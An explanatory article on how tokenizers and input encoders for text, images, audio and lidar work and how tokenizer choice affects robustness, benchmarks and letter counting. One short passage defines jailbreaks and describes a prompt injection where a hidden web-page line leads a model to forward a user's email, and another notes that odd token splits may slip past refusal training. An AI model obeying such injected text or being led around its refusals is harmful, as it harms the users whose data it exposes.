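# How tokenization and input encoding shape model behavior and safety

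## How text, images and sound become model inputs

Tokenization converts text into a sequence of numbered units, called tokens, that a language model can process. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word. The tokenizer, the program that does this, is ordinary fixed software that runs before the model and again at the end to turn the model's output numbers back into text. Models that take pictures, speech or laser scans rely on similar software, which cuts an image into small squares or a recording into short slices. Together, these steps are called input encoding.

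A model receives only what its encoding preserves of the original text or image. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) blames tokenization for many familiar problems in language models, including trouble with spelling, reversing a string, simple arithmetic and languages other than English. This is a teacher's diagnosis without experiments to support it, and training data and model size could explain part of every problem on the list. Working out how much the encoding contributes first requires understanding what it does.

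### From a string to lists of numbers

Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, a reference page for a widely used open-source library, divides tokenization into four steps. The tokenizer cleans up the text, splits it into word-like chunks, breaks each chunk into tokens and looks up their numbers, and adds any structural markers the model requires.

Normalization is the clean-up step that rewrites input into a standard form before the tokenizer splits it. GPT-2 skips this step, so "Hello world" passes through unchanged. Other tokenizers do change the text. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows the tokenizer for one version of BERT, an early Google language model, turning "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?", which removes the accents and the capital letter before the text reaches the model.

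The tokenizer next splits the text into chunks, a step called pre-tokenization. GPT-2's rule splits "Hello world" into "Hello" and " world", with the space at the start of the second chunk. It also separates letters from digits and from punctuation. Karpathy and Turgutlu recount that OpenAI added the rule because the tokenizer otherwise used its limited vocabulary on near-duplicates such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Such rules differ from model to model. For example, if a sentence contains an accidental double space, BERT's tokenizer drops the extra space, while GPT-2's keeps it. Because no token can span two chunks, most of these rules prevent even a common phrase like "New York" from becoming a single token.

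The tokenizer then breaks each chunk into entries from its vocabulary, the fixed list of all tokens it can use. "Hello" and " world" are frequent enough to have their own entries, so they become tokens 15496 and 995. The numbers are only labels, and their relative size doesn't matter. The word "world" without its leading space is a different token with an unrelated number.

Inside the model, each number picks out one row of a large table. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one per vocabulary entry, and each row is a list of hundreds of numbers or more, called an embedding. The rows start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. From here on, the model computes only with embeddings. The embedding for " world" contains information about the word's letters only if training has put it there.

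### Byte-pair encoding

Vocabularies with entries such as " world" are commonly built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a way of compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into smaller pieces. Translation systems with a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words could not handle words outside the list, a particular problem in German because its speakers freely form new compounds. If the list contains pieces of words instead, the system can spell out a new word from pieces it already has.

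Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* illustrates byte-pair encoding (BPE) with a corpus of five distinct words, "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters in these words: b, g, h, n, p, s and u. BPE counts every pair of adjacent symbols across the corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again.

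| Round | Counts of adjacent pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u+g 20, p+u 17, u+n 16, h+u 15, g+s 5, b+u 4 | ug |
| 2 | u+n 16, h+ug 15, p+u 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+u 4 | un |
| 3 | h+ug 15, p+un 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+un 4 | hug |

The first round merges u+g, the most frequent pair, which occurs 20 times (10 in "hug", 5 in "pug" and 5 in "hugs"). The pair p+u was second with 17, but five of those came from "pug", where the u is now part of "ug". Its count drops to 12, so the second round merges u+n instead. After three rounds the vocabulary has ten entries, and the corpus has shrunk from 113 symbols to 62. A real tokenizer runs for tens of thousands of rounds, and the developer sets the vocabulary size by choosing when to stop.

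To encode a word that was not in the corpus, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug" starts as b, u, g. Only the first of the three merges applies, so the result is b + ug. "Unhug" starts as five letters and ends as un + hug. That split happens to match how an English speaker would divide the word, but BPE merged "un" because those letters appear together in "pun" and "bun", not because "un" is a prefix.

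The corpus contains no m or t, so this tokenizer would turn both "mug" and "tug" into a catch-all "unknown" token followed by "ug", and the model would receive identical input for the two. GPT-2 and many later models avoid this by running BPE on bytes. UTF-8, a common text encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters; the Korean syllable 안 takes three. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that starts from all of them can represent any text. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* lists the parts of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary as 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one structural marker. Byte-level models use the 256 bytes without merging, which makes sequences much longer.

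In Hugging Face's library, BPE is more popular than Unigram or WordPiece, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 all use it. Unigram starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it. WordPiece, which BERT uses, merges pairs as BPE does but chooses them by a different score.

### One string, many segmentations

Three token sequences from the ten-entry vocabulary decode to "hugs": hug + s, h + ug + s, and h + u + g + s. The tokenizer always produces hug + s because it applies its merges in a fixed order.

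The one sequence of tokens that a tokenizer normally produces for a string is its canonical segmentation. Any other sequence from the same vocabulary that spells the same string is an alternative segmentation. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text, so even a short sentence has an enormous number of them. They all look the same to a person reading the decoded text, but the model receives them as different inputs, with different token IDs, embeddings and lengths.

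With a standard BPE tokenizer, a model is trained only on the canonical tokenization of each string. Chat users normally can't send any other tokenization either, but someone running the model on their own machine can give it any token sequence. Chat users can still misspell a word or insert a character, which changes the string and may change how the surrounding text is tokenized.

### The tokenizer comes first, the model afterwards

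Developers build the tokenizer separately, before they train the model and often on different text. Karpathy and Turgutlu stress that this difference can be deliberate. If a developer puts a lot of Japanese into the tokenizer's corpus, BPE makes more merges for Japanese, and Japanese text then takes fewer tokens. The mix of languages and program code in that corpus determines which kinds of text get shorter sequences, whatever the model later trains on.

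The vocabulary stays frozen once model training begins, because the model ties what it learns to particular row numbers, and renumbering would attach the old rows to the wrong strings. Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer instead of building their own. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's OPT models took over GPT-2's tokenizer unchanged, and that MPT-7B-8k and the Pythia models took theirs from GPT-NeoX-20B. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) objects that an inherited vocabulary often fits neither the languages nor the uses of the new model. If the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text, the vocabulary can also contain under-trained tokens, which were common enough in the tokenizer's corpus to get an entry but which the model rarely or never saw in training.

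Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text that may run to trillions of tokens. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further on example conversations so that it follows instructions. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and uses far less text than pretraining. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

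The same tokenizer serves every stage, but conversations, unlike plain documents, need markers for where the user's message begins and where the model's reply should start. These markers are special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure. GPT-2 had only one, number 50256, which marks the end of a document, while chat models have more. The software inserts the numbers of special tokens directly, bypassing BPE. If a user types the characters that a special token displays as, a carefully configured tokenizer treats them as ordinary text.

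The markers matter for security because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page it has just fetched as a single sequence of token numbers. A prompt injection occurs when, for example, the web page contains a hidden line telling the model to forward the user's email, and the model follows it as if the user had asked. The user is more often the victim of a prompt injection, whereas a jailbreak usually comes from a user who wants a forbidden answer.

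### Images

An image has no words to split at, so the usual method is to cut it into a grid. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the Vision Transformer, which treats small squares of pixels, called patches, the way a language model treats tokens. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, the number of patches is

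L = HW / P²

A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. With P = 16, the grid is 14 by 14, so L = 50,176 / 256 = 196 patches. With P = 1, every pixel is its own patch, so L = 50,176.

Each 16-by-16 patch holds three color values per pixel, 768 numbers in all. The model arranges these numbers in a list and multiplies it by a matrix learned in training to get the patch's embedding. Each text token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of embeddings, but a patch's embedding is computed from its pixels, so two patches that differ in a single pixel will generally get slightly different embeddings. The model then adds a learned list of numbers to each patch's embedding to record the patch's place in the grid. In the usual design for a model that handles both pictures and text, as described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a visual encoder turns the patches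 into a sequence of "visual tokens" that the language model can use alongside the word embeddings.

Using single pixels as units would take far more computing. Going from P = 16 to P = 1 multiplies the number of units by 256. Standard attention, which these models use to relate parts of the input, compares every unit with every other, so the number of comparisons rises about 65,000-fold. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes patches as lossy compression that developers accepted to save computing. The paper notes that an uncompressed image of this size takes about 147 kilobytes and a text of 196 words takes about 1.15 kilobytes, yet both become 196 embeddings.

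Cutting an image into patches does not necessarily lose information. The base version of the Vision Transformer turns the 768 numbers in each patch into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the 768-by-768 matrix that does this can be reversible. Even if fine detail is preserved, it may be harder for later layers to use once it is combined into a single embedding. Information is more likely to be lost earlier, when software shrinks a large photograph to the size the model accepts.

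### Sound and laser scans

A microphone records air pressure many thousands of times a second, which is too many values to feed into a model one by one. One solution is a spectrogram, a table showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch at each moment. Whisper, the speech recognizer that OpenAI described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), first converts all audio to 16,000 samples a second. Every 10 milliseconds, it then summarizes a 25-millisecond window as 80 numbers, one per band of pitch, so a second of speech becomes 100 overlapping frames. Later layers often reduce the number of frames. For example, the speech model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) also starts with a frame every 10 milliseconds but passes only 12.5 embeddings a second to its language model.

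The other solution is to turn sound into a sequence of discrete tokens, like text. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the neural codecs that do this. An encoder network converts the recording into frames, a quantizer replaces each frame with an entry from a fixed codebook, and a decoder network can rebuild the audio from the entries. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that one recent open model represents each second of audio as 40 codes from a codebook of 4,096 entries, so a minute of audio takes up 2,400 tokens. The codes have their own range in the model's vocabulary, and special tokens mark where a sound clip starts and ends. Since 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12, each code carries at most 12 bits, and the model receives at most 480 bits of information about each second of sound.

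Lidar, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars, produces a list of points where its pulses bounced off something. The list has no fixed length or order. A common front end (the processing between the sensor and the model's first layer) divides the space around the car into a grid of boxes or upright columns and condenses the points in each cell into one list of features, which the model receives as a single unit.

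### Three ways an encoding can affect a model

An encoding can discard information. BERT's tokenizer erased the accents in the example above, and the toy tokenizer merged "mug" with "tug". Altıntaş and colleagues report that the tokenizer of Google's T5 model cannot represent curly braces, which many programming languages use heavily. A model can use context to guess what is missing, but neither more training nor a larger model makes it possible to distinguish two inputs that the encoding has made identical.

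Encoding can also preserve information but make it hard for the model to use. The token "hug" completely determines its three letters, and anyone with the vocabulary list can look them up. The model has only an embedding of the token, so it must learn the spelling indirectly from its training text. Word structure can be hard to recover for the same reason. A tokenizer that splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s" lets the model reuse what it has learned about "dog", as Altıntaş and colleagues note, while one with a single entry for "dogs" combines the noun and the plural in one token. Scale and better data can plausibly help with these problems, so a failure of this sort in one model may be absent from its successor even if the tokenizer has not changed.

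Finally, an encoding can produce inputs that training never covered. Some contain under-trained tokens, whose embeddings have had little or no adjustment. Others split ordinary text in unusual ways. For example, h + u + g + s is a valid encoding of "hugs", but that sequence may never have appeared in training. Coverage can also differ between stages of training. Pretraining includes so much text, with so many typos and odd spellings, that the model may well understand a strangely split request, while refusal training covers a much smaller set of requests, nearly all of them split the normal way. Such a model could understand a harmful request well enough to answer it and fail to refuse.

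## What changes when only the tokenizer changes

Comparing released models is a poor way to measure the effect of a tokenizer. Qwen 3 and Llama 3 have different tokenizers, but they also differ in architecture, training data and training length, so any of these differences could explain a gap in their test scores. Isolating the tokenizer's effect requires models that match in everything else, and few such models exist because pretraining is expensive.

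### Fourteen tokenizers, one recipe

To study tokenizers that developers use, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models for TokSuite, each with a different existing tokenizer. These include the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and ByT5, a Google model that takes raw bytes as input. All 14 models use the Llama 3.2 architecture and have about one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) outside the embedding table. Training used documents from the same sources in the same order and stopped after about 100 billion tokens per model, of which 40 billion were English and 15 billion each were Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

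Even the models' random starting values match. The researchers combined the 14 vocabularies into one list and drew a single starting embedding for each entry. If two tokenizers both include " world", their models begin training with the same embedding for it.

The test starts from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and then altered them as real users might, by adding typos, dropping accents, writing Chinese in Latin letters, typing Turkish as if on an English keyboard and swapping letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. With 64 more base questions on arithmetic and science, the test has about 5,000 items. The software computes the probability a model assigns to each option, adjusts it for the option's length in bytes, and takes the option with the highest result as the model's choice.

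Each model's score is the share of its clean-text accuracy that it loses on the altered questions:

relative drop = (A_clean − A_altered) / A_clean

A model that is right on 80% of the clean questions and 60% of the altered ones has a drop of 0.25. Lower is better, and a negative drop means the model did better on the altered text.

### Styled letters, typos and formulas

On average, the models lost about a quarter of their accuracy. The table shows eight of the 14 tokenizers. TokenMonster is an independent project with an unusual splitting method, XGLM is a multilingual model from Meta, Comma is a model trained on openly licensed text, and Tekken is Mistral's tokenizer.

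| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Training text (GB) | Clean accuracy | Average drop | Drop on styled Unicode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
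| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 411 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Mean of all 14 | | | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The clearest result is in the last column. Unicode, the standard catalog of characters, includes circled, double-struck and full-width versions of ordinary letters, which people read easily. Most tokenizers pass these on as rare symbols or strings of bytes, and the models that use them lost about half their accuracy. XGLM's tokenizer first applies NFKC, a standard normalization that turns most of these characters into plain letters, and its model lost only 0.11.

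NFKC does not protect against upside-down text, which it leaves unchanged. On that text, XGLM lost 0.87 of its accuracy, more than any other model. NFKC also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so a model whose tokenizer applies it cannot tell the two apart or write the superscript.

Typos show the effect of splitting more directly. When "doctor" becomes "doctro", GPT-2's tokenizer replaces one familiar token with "doct" and "ro". ByT5's tokenizer produces the same letters with the last two swapped. On English spelling and grammar errors, ByT5 lost 0.04, while the average model lost 0.11. Noise such as typos and scanning errors also hurt performance more in the other four languages (0.21) than in English (0.15).

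Small formatting changes can matter a lot. All 14 models recognized "m^3" as a unit of volume. Eight recognized "$m^3$", which adds the dollar signs that mark a formula in LaTeX, and only two recognized "$m^{3}$", which also puts braces around the 3.

Some failures occur even when no word is split. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" led six models to a wrong answer, although both words exist as single tokens. The drop therefore reflects both tokenization and the ordinary difficulty of understanding text with errors.

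### The case for consistent splitting

TokenMonster's result is surprising, since its vocabulary is small and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues think the reason is consistency, meaning the same word nearly always gets the same tokens. Gemma 2's vocabulary has separate entries for "hello" and "Hello", and more for the versions with a space in front, so a model trained with it has to learn from data that these are the same word. TokenMonster stores words in lower case and unifies the versions with and without a space, so its model learns one embedding from all of them. Unlike BPE, TokenMonster also looks ahead before choosing a split.

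Some of the detailed results fit this account. When the questions were capitalized, the average model lost 0.14 of its accuracy and TokenMonster lost none. But TokenMonster's biggest advantage was on scientific notation and diagrams, where it lost 0.10 and the average model lost 0.28, and it is hard to see why consistency would help there. BLOOM, a multilingual model whose conventional BPE tokenizer has 250,680 entries, lost only 0.11 on the same items. Altıntaş and colleagues offer the explanation as speculation. They did not measure how consistent each tokenizer is or train a second version of TokenMonster without the consistency.

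### Does the tokenizer matter more than scale?

The paper's strongest claim is that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size, training time or data does. The main evidence is three models that use the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. Their average drop was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at one billion and 0.22 at seven billion, while their clean accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.87 to 0.93. Size improved the models' clean accuracy more than their robustness.

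But the conclusion is too strong. The step from 0.26 to 0.22 looks small only when compared with TokenMonster. The other 13 tokenizers lie between 0.22 and 0.27, so going from one billion to seven billion parameters helped about as much as switching from Llama's tokenizer to the best of them. On noisy English text, the drop shrank by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.09.

Results from released models are even harder to reconcile with it. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which has the same tokenizer as their own Qwen model but is larger and trained on far more text. Its accuracy dropped by 0.11, against 0.26 for their version, though the two had almost the same clean accuracy (0.87 and 0.88). Gemma-2-9B dropped by 0.13, also against 0.26. The tokenizer can't explain these differences, but the comparisons don't show whether size, data or training time does. Qwen's improvement of 0.15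 is about twice TokenMonster's lead over the average tokenizer. On styled Unicode, however, the released models still lost 0.46 on average, so more training helped little in that category, while normalization helped a lot.

TokenMonster's lead means less than it seems to, because its model had the lowest accuracy on clean text, at 0.76 against a mean of 0.84. Multiplying each model's clean accuracy by the share it kept on altered text gives roughly 0.63 for TokenMonster and 0.64 for the average model, so TokenMonster's model did about as well as the others on altered text.

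Another experiment in the paper shows how misleading a relative drop can be. Re-scoring the Gemma 2 model with a method that converts token probabilities into exact byte probabilities reduced its drop from 0.26 to 0.17, level with TokenMonster. But it also reduced the model's clean accuracy from 0.86 to about 0.65, and few developers would accept that loss for a smaller drop.

The test is also small for the comparisons it has to support. In any one language, a single question moves clean accuracy by 2.5 points, and the 5,000 items are variants of about 100 base questions, so they are far from independent. Three training runs of the Llama model from different random starts gave average drops ranging from 0.24 to 0.27. That spread is enough to reorder most of the ranking, but not enough to explain TokenMonster's lower drop of 0.17. Because the test is multiple choice, it can't show how typos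 affect a model that writes its own answers or follows instructions.

The models also trained on different amounts of text, because they were given equal numbers of tokens. ByT5's tokens are single bytes, so its model trained on 100 gigabytes, while XGLM's trained on 477. As a check, the researchers retrained four models on identical text, and the drops were between 0.23 and 0.25. They conclude that the amount of text does not explain robustness. But Comma, which had been ahead of Llama, Gemma and Qwen by 0.22 to 0.26, was level with them on equal text. The check also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, whose models had trained on the least text.

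Finally, changing only the tokenizer still changes several things at once. TokenMonster differs from Llama's tokenizer in its algorithm, vocabulary size, training language, normalization and pre-tokenization, and Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate their effects. The models also differ in size once the embedding tables are counted, ranging from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters in total, according to *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026).

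Lopardo and colleagues re-tested the 14 models on a broad set of standard benchmarks. The best and worst average scores differed by 4.5 percentage points, and scores on one benchmark, ANALOGICAL, ranged from 36% to 82%. So the choice of tokenizer matters well beyond typos. What makes a tokenizer good is much less clear. XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma all have vocabularies of around 250,000 entries, but their rankings vary widely. Across 159 models and nine languages, the researchers tried 29 tokenizer measures that don't require training a model, such as tokens per word. None reliably predicted performance.

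### Typos and missing words

Deleting a word from a sentence removes that word's tokens and usually leaves the others unchanged. Changing one letter makes the tokenizer split the word again, which can turn a single familiar token into several unrelated ones. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured the difference by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to get from the clean sequence to the noisy one, then dividing by the length of the clean sequence.

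On a measure of how much noise disturbs the token sequence, replacing 10% of characters at random scored between 0.66 and 0.86, depending on the tokenizer. Deleting 10% of words scored 0.09 to 0.11. Character noise disturbed the sequence 6.2 to 9.8 times as much as word deletion did.

However, the ratio compares equal rates of damage, and a sentence has many more characters than words. If each letter has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one change. The gap is smaller for a single edit. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

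The difference also affects how models behave. Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers for search and comparison. Deleting words reduced quality by nearly the same proportion in each model, with a standard deviation across models of 2.2% of the mean. Character noise raised that figure to 14.2%, but it was only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups of models that each shared a tokenizer. This suggests that tokenizers cause much of the variation, although the models in each group also have similar architectures. At 10% character noise, a model that reads single characters kept 70% of its performance on clean text, while three models with ordinary tokenizers and the same final training kept 49% to 55%.

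In 18 language models, the researchers found a weaker form of the same pattern, with spreads of 2.0% and 4.8%. Larger size did not help. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, character noise shifted the predictions of the 72-billion-parameter model more than those of the 3-billion-parameter model (0.36 against 0.31, where 0 means no change). This supports Altıntaş and colleagues on size, although predictions can shift without making an answer wrong.

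Further training on noisy text reduced the average shift that character noise caused in the language models' predictions from 0.30 to 0.17, with no change to any tokenizer. The effect of an edit also depends on more than the number of tokens it disturbs. When Tao and colleagues matched word and character edits for token disturbance, removing a word still moved a sentence's representation about three times as far as a character edit did. A respelled word still gives clues to the original, unlike a deleted one.

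### Bits per byte

Benchmark scores are noisy in small models, so researchers who compare tokenizers often measure how well each model predicts ordinary text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a loss of 10 bits. The sum of the losses, L, is the number of bits the model would need to encode the text.

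Dividing L by the number of tokens, N, is no good for comparing tokenizers, because each one cuts the same text into a different number of tokens. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, B, which depends only on the text. The result is called bits per byte:

L / B = (N / B) × (L / N)

Bits per byte is therefore tokens per byte times average loss per token. It depends on the tokenizer, although many papers say it doesn't. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this dependence by applying the metric to models that have learned nothing.

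An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every entry in its vocabulary. If there are V entries, each token has a probability of 1/V and costs log₂ V bits, so

bits per byte of an untrained model = (N / B) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which lowers the first factor, but it also makes each token a choice among more entries, which raises the second. The two changes do not cancel. For BPE tokenizers on English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo's results work out as follows:

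| Vocabulary size | Tokens per byte | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 0.222 | 14.56 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.197 | 20.00 | 3.93 |

None of the three models has learned anything, yet the one with about 24,000 vocabulary entries looks far better than the one that reads bytes. This is because the BPE tokenizer has already put common English strings into the vocabulary, so choosing entries at random produces something closer to English than choosing bytes at random. The best vocabulary size depends on the text. It was 504 entries for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian.

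The tokenization algorithm matters too. SuperBPE is a variant of BPE that allows tokens to span several words. With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, an untrained SuperBPE model scored 0.88 bits per byte better than an untrained BPE model.

Comparisons of trained models may still be valid, because Schaeffer and Koyejo do not measure how much of the head start survives training. But their finding weakens one argument for TokSuite. Altıntaş and colleagues take the similar bits-per-byte curves of their 14 models as a sign that all were equally well trained, and a measure that favors some tokenizers from the outset can't establish that. The critique does not apply to TokSuite's robustness scores, which are based on accuracy.

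### Better prediction, similar test scores

For trained models, Schaeffer and Koyejo used those that Meister (2026) released in *TokEval*, covering 85 tokenizers. Meister built the tokenizers from scratch, varying the training text, the pre-tokenization rule and the algorithm, which makes it possible to separate the effects of design choices that off-the-shelf tokenizers mix together. All the models have 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order, which avoids TokSuite's problem of unequal text. However, model size still varies with the tokenizer, from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters, as does the number of tokens in those documents, from 9.0 to 10.5 billion.

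If predicting text better meant performing better, bits per byte and test scores would have a strong negative correlation. Schaeffer and Koyejo computed both on the same benchmark text and found very little:

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | pick the grammatical sentence of two | +0.02 |
| MBPP | write short Python programs | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | write short Python programs | −0.28 |
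| GSM8K | solve school math problems | −0.30 |

Even on GSM8K, differences in bits per byte account for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise is part of the reason, because scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs, which would hide a moderate correlation. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because BLiMP has the least noisy scores of the four benchmarks and the weakest correlation.

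Bits per byte also measures things that don't affect a multiple-choice score. Suppose a question asks which equipment keeps mold out of the lungs, and the right option is "breathing mask". The bits a model needs for this answer have up to three parts. Some bits go to giving one of the listed options instead of another sensible reply, some to choosing the mask over the other options, and, if several wordings would count as the same answer, some to the exact wording. Accuracy depends only on the model's preference among the options.

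Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated the parts for 49 models from the two collections, on four multiple-choice benchmarks, each scored in two ways. In all 16 comparisons, changing the tokenizer mostly shifted the probability that a model would give one of the listed options, which has no effect on accuracy.

Meister's own analysis also suggests this. Statistical properties of a tokenizer's output, such as how evenly it uses its vocabulary, predicted bits per byte well, with correlations of up to 0.80 in absolute value. Task accuracy was associated with more specific properties, such as how the tokenizer splits numbers and line breaks. A developer who picked a tokenizer by bits per byte alone could easily miss these properties.

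### Why no measure is neutral

A better formula won't remove the head start. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can meet three reasonable requirements at once, a result they call the tokenizer trilemma. The first is that only the true probabilities of texts should get the best score. The second is that two models that give every text the same probability should get the same score, however their tokenizers split the text. The third is that untrained models should tie.

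The conflict appears with two untrained models, A and B, whose tokenizers lead them to give different probabilities to the same texts. Suppose texts actually occur with A's probabilities. In principle, someone could build a third model that uses A's tokenizer but gives every text exactly the probability B gives it. A must beat this third model, because only the true probabilities may score best. The third model must tie with B, because equal predictions must score equally. A therefore beats B, so the two untrained models do not tie.

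Bits per byte meets the first two requirements but not the third. It is a sound way to find which combination of tokenizer and model encodes a text in the fewest bits. Subtracting the score an untrained model gets with each tokenizer makes untrained models tie, and the result shows how much each model has improved from its own untrained score. But two models with identical predictions can then get different scores.

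The choice of measure can change which vocabulary size looks best. One measure already in use, the unigram-normalized loss, compares a model with a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Its users had defended it by citing a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which is closely related to bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came from pooling models of different sizes, since larger models do better on both measures. After they controlled for size, it fell to 0.057. At every model size, bits per character was best with the largest vocabulary tested, which had 96,256 entries, while the unigram-normalized loss was best with vocabularies of between 10,240 and 48,128 entries.

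## Spelling, arithmetic and text that stops mid-word

Three familiar failures are specific enough to trace to where the tokenizer cuts the text: miscounted letters, wrong sums, and odd continuations of a prompt that stops mid-word. Average scores can't show how a tokenizer causes a particular mistake.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

"How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" became a well-known test because language models often got it wrong. If the tokenizer splits the word into "straw" and "berry", the model must have learned from other text that the first token contains one r and the second contains two, and it must then add them.

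Tokenization does not make letter counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of r's in a string is always the sum of the r's in its tokens. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token. Finding out how well real models have learned these counts requires experiments.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models of GPT-4o's generation on strings of four to ten characters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but found the position of its last occurrence only 32% of the time. Counting errors hardly depended on how the tokenizer split the word, which suggests that tokenization isn't their main cause. The number of tokens had a correlation of only −0.05 with correct counting, compared with −0.21 for the word's length and −0.31 for the true count. Tokenization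 mattered more for finding a letter. GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a longer token (−0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last). These correlations are weak, but no other property the researchers checked had a stronger one.

Letter-counting scores can also overstate a model's ability. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models nearly always give the same answer, typically 1, and that the small models it tested do little better than chance. Most letters in a short word appear only once, so a model that nearly always answers 1 can do well on an ordinary test. That may be why Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size, at counting letters in CharBench (72% against 62%).

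Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case against the tokenizer in *SyntaxBench*, which tested eight newer open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When asked for the length of an English word, models without reasoning were right on 98% of single-token words and 46% of words with six or more tokens. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. But words with more tokens are usually longer, so this trend can't show whether the errors come from the number of tokens or the length of the word.

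Their comparison with random strings is more useful. On five of the six tasks, the random strings were as long as the English words, but tokenizers cut them into shorter pieces, with 1.9 letters per token instead of 3.2. If unfamiliar text were the problem, the random strings should be harder. Of 197 comparisons across all the tasks, 172 showed no significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25.

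The most direct test is to show the same model the same word in a different encoding. When Zheng and colleagues split each word into single-character tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's letter-counting accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. In *See the Text* (2025), a small Qwen model improved from 58.0% to 63.8% when it read the text as an image. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding spelling information to the embeddings also helps, and that it changed one model's count of the r's in "strawberry" from 2 to the correct 3.

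So some of the errors do occur because tokens hide spelling. But Llama still miscounted more than a quarter of the time when every letter was a separate token. The unfamiliar format may have reduced its accuracy, so the seven-point gain could understate the role of spelling. On CUTE, another benchmark of character tasks, the same model's score fell from 68.0 to 52.7 with this format.

### Counting in 2026

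Dellinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* that most models answered the strawberry question correctly by July 2026, but adds that developers may simply have trained them on it. OpenAI's new voice model, GPT-Live-1, still failed, and it also found only two e's in "seventeen", which has four. In September, Landymore (2026) described a clip in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" aloud, letter by letter, and still gave a count of three. An OpenAI employee said that the voice model could have passed the question to a stronger model but hadn't. These are anecdotes about a weaker model, but if the count is still wrong after the model has spelled the word out, tokenization hiding the letters is a poor explanation for the error.

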